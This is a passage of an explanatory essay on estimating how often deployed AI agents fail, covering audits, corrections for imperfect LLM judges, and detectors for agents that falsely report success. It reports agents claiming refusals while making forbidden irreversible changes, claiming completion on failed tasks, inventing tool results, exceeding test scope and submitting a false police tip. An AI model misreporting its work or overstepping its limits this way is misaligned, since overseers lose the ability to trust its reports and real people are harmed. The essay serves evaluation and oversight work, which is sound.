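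The correction also widens the margin of error. With 200 audits, the margin grows from 4.5 points to 5.9, even if the retailer knows the reviewers' error rates exactly. If the retailer estimates those rates by having experts recheck 50 successes and 50 failures, the margin is 7.8 points, and more ordinary audits cannot bring it below about 5.1. Most of this remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the share of successes that reviewers wrongly fail (2%), because successes are much more common than failures.

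The formula also requires reviewers to make mistakes at the same rate in every group, and they may not. Suppose they never mark a good refund as a failure and catch every failure the agent admits, but miss half the failures it reports as successes. If the two kinds of failure are equally common, reviewers miss 25% of failures overall. A retailer that audits only reported successes and uses 25% in the formula will estimate an error rate of 10% for that group when the true rate is 15%, because reviewers miss 50% of the failures there.

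### What a transcript can show

A reviewer who reads only the refund agent's log can check whether the agent followed the returns policy, called the payment tool and correctly reported the tool's reply, but not whether the money arrived. Such a reviewer would pass all 600 false successes, and the audit would estimate an error rate of 6% no matter how many runs it covered. Measuring how often such reviewers are wrong would require looking up payments, and those lookups could be used to label the sample directly.

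In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured how agents' statements differ from their actions. Nine models performed 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT software. A program compared the database before and after each run and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change that the task didn't allow. In one task, a change to an IT system needed a board's approval, so the agent was supposed to stop and wait. Llama 3.3 70B made the change anyway in 12 of 16 runs while declaring that it had refused. A grader who relied on that declaration would have counted those 12 runs as safe, though one who checked every tool call might have noticed the change. Other models rarely did this. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.2 caused damage in 16 runs of the same task and declared a refusal in only one.

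Reviewers with access to the database can still miss damage if they check only the fields that the task mentions. The simulated software's automatic checks for this task tested whether an incident had been reopened and whether the change had moved to a new status. Khurdi found 58 damaging runs on the task across all the released results. In 21 of them, the agent left the status unchanged but altered something else, and all 21 passed the automatic checks. Similarly, an auditor who confirms only that a customer received a $40 refund would miss a second refund to someone else.

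### Rare failures

Some failures are too rare for a sample to contain any. If an audit finds none, the usual margin formula gives plus or minus zero, which is clearly wrong. The chance that n random audits are all clean is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 200 clean audits, the error rate could still be 1.5%, or about 150 failures a week. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits, which is 300 hours of lookups. The approximation is poor for very small samples. With five clean audits, it gives an upper bound of 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

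An average error rate can also hide a rare but unusually harmful failure. Suppose five of the week's 10,000 runs send money to the wrong customer. A random sample of 200 has only about a 10% chance of including even one of them.

### Failures that appear only sometimes

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next. Khurdi repeated each task 8 to 32 times, starting each run from an identical database, for 2,128 runs in total. No model caused damage in every run of a task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. In a development set of 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, a single run would have looked clean 80% of the time on average. In the main test, which used models that Khurdi had not tried before, the figure was 57.5%. That test had only five such combinations, below the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance.

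More capable models caused damage on fewer tasks, but still intermittently. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Khurdi concludes that testing before deployment cannot certify that an agent is safe, and recommends checking each run just before the agent makes a permanent change.

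The tasks were designed to produce damage in some runs and not others, so the experiment cannot show how common intermittent failures are in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a real example. In 9 of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. Testing with a single run would have had a 79% chance of missing this behavior.

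Intermittent failures do not bias a random sample of runs. If the refund agent fails on a certain kind of request one time in six, about a sixth of the audited runs of that kind will be failures. Testing each kind of request once would not show that those that passed are safe, because the agent could still fail on them later. For the same reason, a label from last week's run may not be correct for the next run of the same request.

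### Failures that nobody reads

Evidence of a failure can be in the logs for months before anyone looks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other behaviors, models submitting sensitive forms on real websites. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a test in which it invented and performed tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, ten weeks later. The police learned of it only when the company told them on October 7. Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded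 it.

Unlike the refund agent's log, this one contained everything a reviewer needed. But if an agent does something like this once in 10,000 runs, an audit of 200 runs has only a 2% chance of including it. A reviewer who used the test's instructions as a checklist might also have passed the run. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions."

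For failures this rare, searching every log is more practical than sampling, but a search can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. The company discovered that set in August and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

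Any incidents among the other 472 million transcripts are ones the first scan missed. If people checked a random sample of 3,000 of these transcripts and found no incidents, then by the 3/n rule, the sample alone still could not rule out about 470,000 missed cases.

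## Correcting a model judge with human labels

A language model can read all 10,000 of the refund agent's runs in a week, while employees can check only a few hundred. The model's verdicts contain errors, but the employees' labels show how large those errors are. Several formulas combine the verdicts and labels into one estimate of the agent's error rate. They differ in precision and in whether labels from one week or agent can be reused for another.

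### Why the raw pass rate is biased

A judge's pass rate, p, depends on the agent's accuracy, θ, and on the judge's own sensitivity, q₁, and specificity, q₀:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an imperfect judge's pass rate equals the agent's true accuracy only when the judge wrongly passes as many runs as it wrongly fails. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this happens only at an accuracy of 75%. This judge passes 60% of runs from an agent that is right half the time and 87% from one that is right 95% of the time, so a 45-point improvement in accuracy raises the pass rate by only 27 points. In simulations with this judge, ordinary 95% intervals around the pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values.

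For a judge that has only the refund agent's log and so accepts every confirmation, q₁ is 1, q₀ is 0.5 and p is 0.94.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving that equation for θ gives the same correction as for mistaken human reviewers, here written with q₀ and q₁:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the refund agent, the correction gives (0.94 + 0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1 − 1) = 0.88, the true accuracy.

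The estimate depends on accurate values of q₁ and q₀. Suppose the retailer measures the judge's specificity on a set of easier failures, most of which the agent admits, and gets 0.8. The formula then returns 0.74/0.8 = 92.5%, an error rate of 7.5% instead of 12%. The retailer could not detect this mistake from this week's verdicts.

Even with labels from the right week, the correction can be imprecise. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, for n verdicts, m₀ labeled failures and m₁ labeled successes:

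variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Suppose employees audit 200 random runs and the judge reads the other 9,800. The audits include about 24 failures, and only those are used to estimate q₀. The corrected failure rate then has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 2.5 percentage points. The failure rate from the audits alone has a standard error of 2.3 points, so adding the judge's 9,800 verdicts makes the estimate slightly worse.

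With 200 labeled failures, the standard error would fall to about 1 point. Lee and colleagues propose labeling a small pilot set, then dividing the remaining labels between successes and failures based on where the judge is weaker. But the retailer doesn't know which runs are failures until it audits them, and finding 200 by random sampling would take about 1,670 audits.

The same paper shows when the correction beats using human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when the agent is right half the time, which is the most favorable case, and about 92% when the agent is right 88% of the time. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, met this condition, though stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark,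 AlpacaEval, so a judge has to be tested on the task it will be used for.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which dates from 2023, uses the audits to measure how far the judge's average is off. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all:

estimated accuracy = judge's pass rate on unaudited runs − (judge's pass rate on audited runs − true success rate on audited runs)

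The term in parentheses is the judge's average excess on the audited runs. If those runs are a random sample, their excess equals that of the other runs on average, so subtracting it removes the bias, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

Suppose the 200 audits include 18 admitted failures, where 12 would be typical, and 12 false successes. The audit alone gives an error rate of 30/200, or 15%. The judge passes 182 of the audited runs (91%), but only 170 (85%) really succeeded, so the judge overstates the success rate by 6 points. It passes about 94% of the other runs, so the corrected success rate is 94% − 6%, or 88%. This gives an error rate of 12%, which is correct. The formula can correct for the extra admitted failures in the sample because the judge's verdicts on the whole week reveal them, but it can't correct for an unlucky number of false successes, which the judge doesn't detect.

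Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for n unaudited and m audited runs:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)(1 − q₀) + θ(1 − q₁) − (θ − p)²]/m

For the refund agent, this variance is 0.0564/9,800 + 0.0564/200, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the audit alone. The judge's verdicts contain no information beyond the closing messages, so the retailer could do as well without a judge by using all 200 audits on confirmations, which would give a standard error of 1.6 points.

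PPI can also do harm. The second term grows with every kind of mistake the judge makes, and with a poor judge it can exceed the variance of the audit alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adding a weight λ:

estimated accuracy = success rate on audited runs + λ × (pass rate on unaudited runs − pass rate on audited runs)

With λ = 1 this is PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the audit alone. The data determine the best value, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is

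λ = θ(1 − θ)(q₀ + q₁ − 1) / [(1 + m/n) p(1 − p)]

A judge no better than guessing has q₀ + q₁ = 1, so its weight is zero and the method falls back on the human labels. For the refund agent's judge, λ is about 0.92, and the gain over plain PPI is negligible. The weight matters more for a stricter judge that also fails a tenth of the successful refunds:

| Method, with 200 random audits | Standard error, original judge | Standard error, stricter judge |
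|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| PPI | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |
| PPI++ | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |

Part of the order in the last column holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that no regular estimator using the same pass-or-fail data can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. For judges that give graded scores, such as one to five, they recommend estimating the average human result separately for each score, since a single weight may fit the scores poorly.

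They then tested the methods on three Chatbot Arena match-ups, each between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges were weak, with q₀ + q₁ between 1.14 and 1.46. Using human labels for a random 10% of each match-up, 90% intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Width of interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |
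| PPI | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 96 points wide rules out almost no win rates. Even with PPI++, judges this weak seem to have added little or nothing to the human labels. Each match-up had only 41 to 49 of those labels, but by the ordinary formula they alone would give an interval at most 26 points wide.

### How many labels a judge can save

With unlimited verdicts, the value of a judge under PPI++ depends only on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the truth. Each human label used with the judge is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without it. For the refund agent, ρ² is about 0.47, so the 200 audits are as informative as about 370 without the judge.

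Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, an unbiased method of correcting its verdicts can at most halve the number of ground truth labels needed, even with unlimited verdicts. The theorem assumes that the true scores and the verdicts are both pass or fail, and that the labeled cases are a random sample. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores.

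The arithmetic behind the factor of two is short. Suppose an agent fails 12% of its runs, and a judge that is better than guessing gives the wrong verdict on at least 12%. The most useful such judge catches every failure and spends its mistakes on false alarms. It then flags 24% of runs, and half of the flagged runs are really successes. For a failure rate of f,

ρ² = (1 − 2f) / (2(1 − f))

which is always below one half. At 12% it is 0.43, so each label is worth about 1.8.

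The refund agent's judge is right on 94% of runs and the agent on only 88%, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply to this judge, but the saving in human labels is still slightly less than half. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful correlation with those labels. For example, a judge that passed every run would be right 88% of the time and save nothing. In experiments on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

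A judge weaker than the models it evaluates can also rank them backwards if nobody corrects its verdicts. Suppose the judge's answers serve as the key, each question has two options, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models can then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where the key marks right answers as wrong, so better models score lower. Real models miss some questions that the judge gets right, but when Llama 3 70B supplied the key for ten leading models on MMLU, their ranking changed substantially, even though Llama was right on 79% of the questions.

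This limit matters most to organizations that deploy the newest model as their agent, because they may have no better model to use as a judge. But the theorem is about accuracy on the specific task, and some results are easier to check than to produce. For example, a weaker model with access to the payment processor's records would judge refunds very accurately.

### Which changes each correction survives

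Rogan–Gladen, PPI and PPI++ all give valid estimates in large samples when there is a fresh random audit every week. Retailers are more likely to want to reuse old labels, and the methods then rely on different assumptions about what has stayed the same since those labels were collected.

Suppose that last month the refund agent failed 6% of its runs and admitted half of those failures. The judge passed 97% of runs, an excess of 3 points over the true accuracy of 94%. This week it passes 94%, and the retailer has no new labels. The estimates are as follows:

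| Method | What must stay the same | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's audit | The error rate | 6% |
| PPI | The judge's average excess | 9% |
| Conditional calibration | The chance of success given the verdict | 8.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 12% |

(Conditional calibration multiplies the share of runs with each verdict by last month's success rate for that verdict.)

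If both kinds of failure doubled, the true error rate is 12% and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate is correct. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen for this kind of change. They assume that the proportion of successes changes between datasets, but that a judge with a fixed prompt keeps the same error rate on successes and the same error rate on failures. In a simulation built on that assumption, they held the true accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labeled set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen was the only method that remained unbiased.

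But perhaps only the admitted failures doubled, because a new model attempted more difficult requests and gave up on more of them. In that case the true error rate is 9%, PPI is right, and Rogan–Gladen is three points too high. The judge now catches two thirds of the failures instead of half, although neither the judge nor its prompt has changed, because specificity also depends on which failures occur.

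PPI++ is no more robust than PPI here. The guarantee from Angelopoulos and colleagues requires the labeled and unlabeled runs to come from the same population. Tuning on last month's data would set λ to about 0.97 and give an estimate of 8.9%. Setting λ to 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), which is 2 for this judge, gives 12%, the same as Rogan–Gladen. Fiedler (2026) proved in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that if only a judge's sensitivity and specificity carry over from the labeled data, this is the value of λ that removes the bias, and it makes PPI++ identical to Rogan–Gladen.

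None of the methods in the table works with the retailer's 1,000 older labeled runs. On those runs, the judge's specificity was 0.86 and its excess was 1 point, so Rogan–Gladen and PPI both give an error rate of 7% for this week. The rise in false successes since then changed both the specificity and the excess but left the pass rate at 94%.

### Reusing labels to compare two agents

Sharing labels is also tempting when a company wants to know whether a new agent is better than the old one. It already has labels for the old agent, and Rogan–Gladen seems to allow it to apply the same sensitivity and specificity to the new one. Fiedler derived the resulting bias in the new agent's estimated accuracy:

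bias = [θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀] / J

Here Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the changes in the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old agent to the new one, and J is q₀ + q₁ − 1 for the old agent. J, known as Youden's index, is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. In the earlier example with easier failures, the specificity was 0.5 instead of 0.8, so the formula gives a bias of 0.12 × 0.3/0.8, or 4.5 points, which is the difference between 92.5% and 88%. When J is small, even a slight mismatch produces a large bias, because J is in the denominator.

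Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. Two larger models judged whether each answer's reasoning led to the correct option, without seeing the final letter. A third of the questions supplied labels. Rogan–Gladen used labels for Qwen only, as a company with an established model and a challenger might. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models. On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate:

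| Judge | Difference in raw pass rates | Rogan–Gladen, with 95% interval | PPI++, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw pass rates favored the wrong model, and the correction made the error two or three times larger, with confidence intervals well away from the true difference. Both judges passed at least 97% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Using separate labels for Gemma in the Rogan–Gladen correction removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ favored the correct model but greatly overstated the difference.

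Fiedler recommends that anyone who reports a corrected estimate also report q₀, q₁ and J with their intervals, and for comparisons the difference in J between the two models. If J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula. These checks gave a clear warning for biology but not for mathematics, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and the intervals for its difference included zero. Rogan–Gladen still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind in mathematics, although the two models were practically tied. Measuring the difference in J also requires labels for both models, so much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid has to be done anyway.

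### Limits on how bad the judge can be

With few labels, estimates of sensitivity and specificity can land on implausible values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, prevent this by restricting them to a plausible range. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, works as follows:

1. Use the labeled cases to compute a range for the share of failures that the judge flags, and another for the share of successes that it wrongly flags. The default is a 75% credible interval, which narrows as labels accumulate.
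2. Write down the probability of all the data, both labeled cases and bare verdicts, for any given error rate and any pair of judge rates.
3. Find the combination that makes the data most probable, considering only judge rates inside the two ranges.

Without the ranges, this procedure is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. The ranges reduce the variance further but introduce some bias if the true rates lie outside them. If a company fixes a wrong range in advance, the bias remains no matter how much data it collects, so a method without ranges eventually becomes more accurate.

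When failures are rare, the share of successes that the judge wrongly flags needs to be estimated most carefully, because successes are so much more common that even a small rate of false alarms can account for many of the flags. The refund agent's judge wrongly flags none. If the retailer assumed it wrongly flagged 1% and used the Rogan–Gladen formula, the estimated error rate would fall from 12% to 10.2%. Assuming that the judge catches 51% of failures instead of 50% would only lower the estimate to 11.8%.

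On sets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the constraints reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same effect as having 10% more labels. Dividing the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%, roughly the same effect as having 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Part of the second gain comes from the grouping, which helps because a judge's mistakes are seldom spread evenly. The theory covers fixed values for the judge's rates, but the experiments used ranges computed from the same labels as the estimate, so only the experiments support the practical version.

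### Calibrating a panel of judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against the usual advice to keep only the most accurate judges when labels are available for calibration. A judge that is right 30% of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because its votes can be reversed. Even a judge with little skill may help if it tends to disagree with the others on difficult cases.

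Li's procedure weights each judge's vote by its record on the labeled cases, adds up the votes to get a probability, and then adjusts that probability to match how often such cases turned out right. The tests used four benchmarks in which judges choose the better of two answers, with panels of 38 to 174 judges and half of each dataset as labeled cases. The measure was the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so lower is better:

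| Benchmark | Five most accurate judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The full panel did better in every comparison here except the one with the ten best judges on LLMBar. Without the final adjustment, removing weak judges sometimes helped. The differences are small in absolute terms. The largest, on RewardBench 2, is between typical probabilities of 98.7% and 99.4% for the right answer.

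These scores assess the probability assigned to each case, and Li did not test whether the average probability matched the overall rate. A retailer could use the panel's probability in place of a single judge's verdict in PPI++. A better prediction would reduce the variance, and the audits would still remove any bias. The gain would depend on what the extra judges could see. If they all read only the refund agent's log, a well-calibrated panel would give nearly every confirmation a 94% chance of being true, and the retailer would still need its audits to find that figure.

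## Runs that report success and have failed

The even split between the refund agent's admitted failures and false successes is invented, but simulated agents have produced hundreds of real examples of both. Advani counted the false successes in two benchmarks, tested whether judges could find them, and proposed replacing the judges with simple word-counting software.

### How often agents report success and fail

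The larger dataset contains 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Eight model families produced them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark compares each run's final state with the state the task required, so its success labels don't depend on what the agent told the customer. By this standard, 1,730 runs failed.

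To separate false successes from admitted failures, Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for two lists of phrases. The first list contained claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "all set", and the second contained refusals and handovers, such as "I cannot". Advani counted a run as a false success if its message contained phrases from only the first list, as an admitted failure if it contained phrases from only the second, and as ambiguous otherwise.

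| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | Admitted | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

People checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 91.5% of them (kappa 0.86), but the check left out the ambiguous runs. If all of those were false successes, the share in retail would be 71%.

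The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A manager therefore can't estimate total failures by multiplying the admitted ones by a standard factor. If 13% of the refund agent's failures are false successes, 600 admitted failures a week imply a total of about 690, or an error rate of 7%. If 79% are, the total is about 2,860 and the error rate is 29%.

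The telecom domain may have had so few false successes because the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain in tau2-bench where the customer can do so, and it had just 15 false successes.

The other set of data comes from AppWorld, where some agents write "success" or "fail" to a database field when they finish, so the phrase lists were unnecessary. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. This sample excludes two agent designs that never wrote "fail", and runs that stopped without writing a status. The two remaining designs had 1,042 runs without a status, and counting them all as failures would lower the share of false successes to 49%. The agents also used much older models, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.

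### Why the judges missed them

Advani asked five judges whether the agent had completed its task in each of a sample of tau2-bench runs. Different prompts showed the full run, omitted the closing message, omitted everything the agent had written to the customer, supplied a checklist, or asked for a turn-by-turn review. No combination of judge and prompt separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65. Three judges also received the task specification, including the list of expected actions, but their AUROC still did not exceed 0.63.

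The proposed explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with completion phrases than for runs with admissions of failure. All five judges were also more suspicious of admitted failures than of false successes. These patterns fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because even a careful judge would be more certain about a failure that the agent had admitted.

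A better test is to change only the closing message and leave the tool calls as they were. Advani did this with 50 admitted failures, using GPT-4o to rewrite the messages as confident reports of completion. Among the 45 runs with explicit signs of failure, the judges GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 (24%). A confident message can therefore mislead a judge, but it usually didn't in this test.

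Removing the closing message should also have helped the judges considerably if it were the main problem. It helped only a little:

| Judge | AUROC, full run | AUROC, closing message removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The judges seem to have failed partly because of the closing messages. The judges also struggled to tell from the tool calls and replies whether the agent had done what the task required.

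### Detectors that count words

The proposed replacement is a small classifier trained on labeled runs. It counts words and pairs of words, gives less weight to those that occur in most runs, and learns which are more common in false successes. Two versions had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85 on tau2-bench, with no task shared between the training and test data. A much larger neural network did no better. The small classifier takes about a millisecond per prediction, compared with four seconds for a judge.

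Advani's labeling method may have made false successes easier to detect than they would be in deployment. Every false success contains a completion phrase by definition, while a successful run can end in any way, including with a correct refusal, so a detector can score well partly by recognizing claims of completion. In tests that allowed the same tasks in the training and test data, hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered AUROC by only 0.001, and leaving out the closing message lowered it from 0.93 to 0.92. But the rest of a conversation also shows whether the agent was fulfilling a request or refusing it. A stricter test would compare false successes only with real successes that made the same claims.

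On AppWorld, a detector that used sequences of tool calls scored 0.95. This overstates its usefulness, because the data contained only failed runs and the detector was separating false successes from admitted failures, which the agent's own status field already does perfectly. The judges' best AppWorld score, 0.54, came from the same comparison, so it doesn't show that they failed. A perfect judge would label every run a failure and, if it gave each label equal confidence, would score 0.5.

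For monitoring, the software would flag the most suspicious runs for people to check. These are the results on tau2-bench when it flagged 10% of runs:

| Method | False successes found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 72% | 50% |
| Best judge | 13% | 58% |

The detector and the judge were tested on different sets of runs, so the shares of false successes they found can't be compared directly, although the detector's was more than five times as large. Going by the figures, false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs and 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags only 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them, even if every flag is correct. The detector still did better relative to chance. Half of its flags were correct, compared with 7% for random flags, while 58% of the judge's flags were correct, compared with 45% for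 random flags.

The user chooses the flag rate, so it does not measure the error rate. Averaging the detector's scores would overestimate the error rate, because training gave false successes the same total weight as real ones, although false successes are much rarer. Advani did not test how well the detector estimates the error rate.

The flags can make an audit more efficient, however. Suppose a detector this good flagged 940 of the refund agent's 9,400 confirmations and found 432 of the 600 false ones. If the retailer spent 57 of its 200 audits on flagged runs and 143 on the others, the margin of error would fall from 3.2 percentage points to about 2.3, roughly the effect of doubling the number of audits. (The retailer's actual log would give a detector nothing to learn from.)

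The detector also has to be retrained for new kinds of work. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 false successes and 100 admitted failures from the new domain raised one version's AUROC to 0.83 but lowered the other's from 0.66 to 0.54. A detector trained on runs by 2024 models reached only 0.73 on newer ones.

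### What newer judges can do

The judges Advani tested were already old or mid-sized by mid-2026, and later results are better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web agents built on GPT-5.2. The judge first writes the success criteria from the task alone, so the agent's behavior can't influence them. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, giving this evidence precedence over the agent's claims. Finally, it checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart, before deciding whether the agent met the user's goal.

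This judge wrongly passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. Even if only half of all failures were false successes, it would miss at most 16% of them. The earlier judges normally use o4-mini and GPT-4o, so this judge's newer model may account for part of the improvement, although Rosset and colleagues attribute it to the combined design choices. The judge also had screenshots, which a customer-service transcript lacks, and a screenshot of an order page can contradict the agent's account.

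*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests estimated success rates. It applies six judging methods, each with five models, to 931 runs by phone agents, 47% of which people had labeled as failures. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The table shows four of the 30 combinations. The estimated error rates follow from each judge's published precision and recall, and the last column shows the average estimation error across 24 pairings of an agent model with a benchmark.

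| Method and model | Accuracy | Successes passed | Failures caught | Estimated error rate | Average miss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 92% | 87% | 45% | 4.0 |
| Simple prompt, Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 96% | 85% | 42% | 6.4 |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | 80% | 98% | 60% | 29% | 17.3 |
| A3 with sub-goals, GPT-5-mini | 78% | 64% | 94% | 63% | 15.9 |

The last two judges have nearly the same accuracy, but one estimates the error rate at 29% and the other at 63%. The most accurate of the 30 judges estimated success rates less closely than several others did, because most of its mistakes were in the same direction.

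The choice of judge model influenced whether the errors were mostly failures passed or successes rejected. Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. With Qwen as the judge model, 71 of the 78 misjudged runs were failures that the judges passed, often runs in which the agent had ignored a condition such as "nearest" or done only part of the task. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 were successes that the judges rejected, often because the evidence of success appeared before the final screenshot. A company that switches judge models could therefore see its estimated error rate jump even though the agent hasn't changed.

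Neither study isolates false successes as Advani did, so their scores include failures that the agent admitted or that were obvious on screen. People also supplied the labels treated as correct, using much the same evidence as the judges. In the phone study, they watched screen recordings and agreed with each other 88% of the time. Neither they nor the judges could see a change that never appeared on screen.

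### Wrong arguments and invented tool results

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared judges with a program that does not rely on opinions. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Most of these return the same output whenever they receive the same request, so the program could work out what the agent should have seen. It checks four things:

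1. The agent called the required tools.
2. The calls used the right arguments, such as the right city or patient.
3. Any changes to stored data were the ones requested.
4. The values in the answer match the correct tool output.

The judges compared each answer with a reference text. On 100 runs labeled by three people, the judges' agreement with the majority label ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge and prompt. Changing the prompt could move a single judge's kappa by as much as 0.39. Gurram wrote the best prompt after looking at this sample, which gave it an advantage.

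The human labels were unreliable too, even though the three people agreed closely with each other. Their reference texts described the task, for example as a weather analysis for Mumbai, but didn't give the correct temperature. The program disagreed with the majority on 18 runs, and the recomputed tool outputs supported the program on 16 of them and the people on none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. A high kappa in this experiment would therefore partly reflect a judge making the same mistakes as the people.

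Gurram also measured how a single error spreads through a run. In 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the researcher replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent received the result for Manchester and continued. These are the error rates according to each method:

| Method | Original runs | Runs with a wrong argument | Increase, in points |
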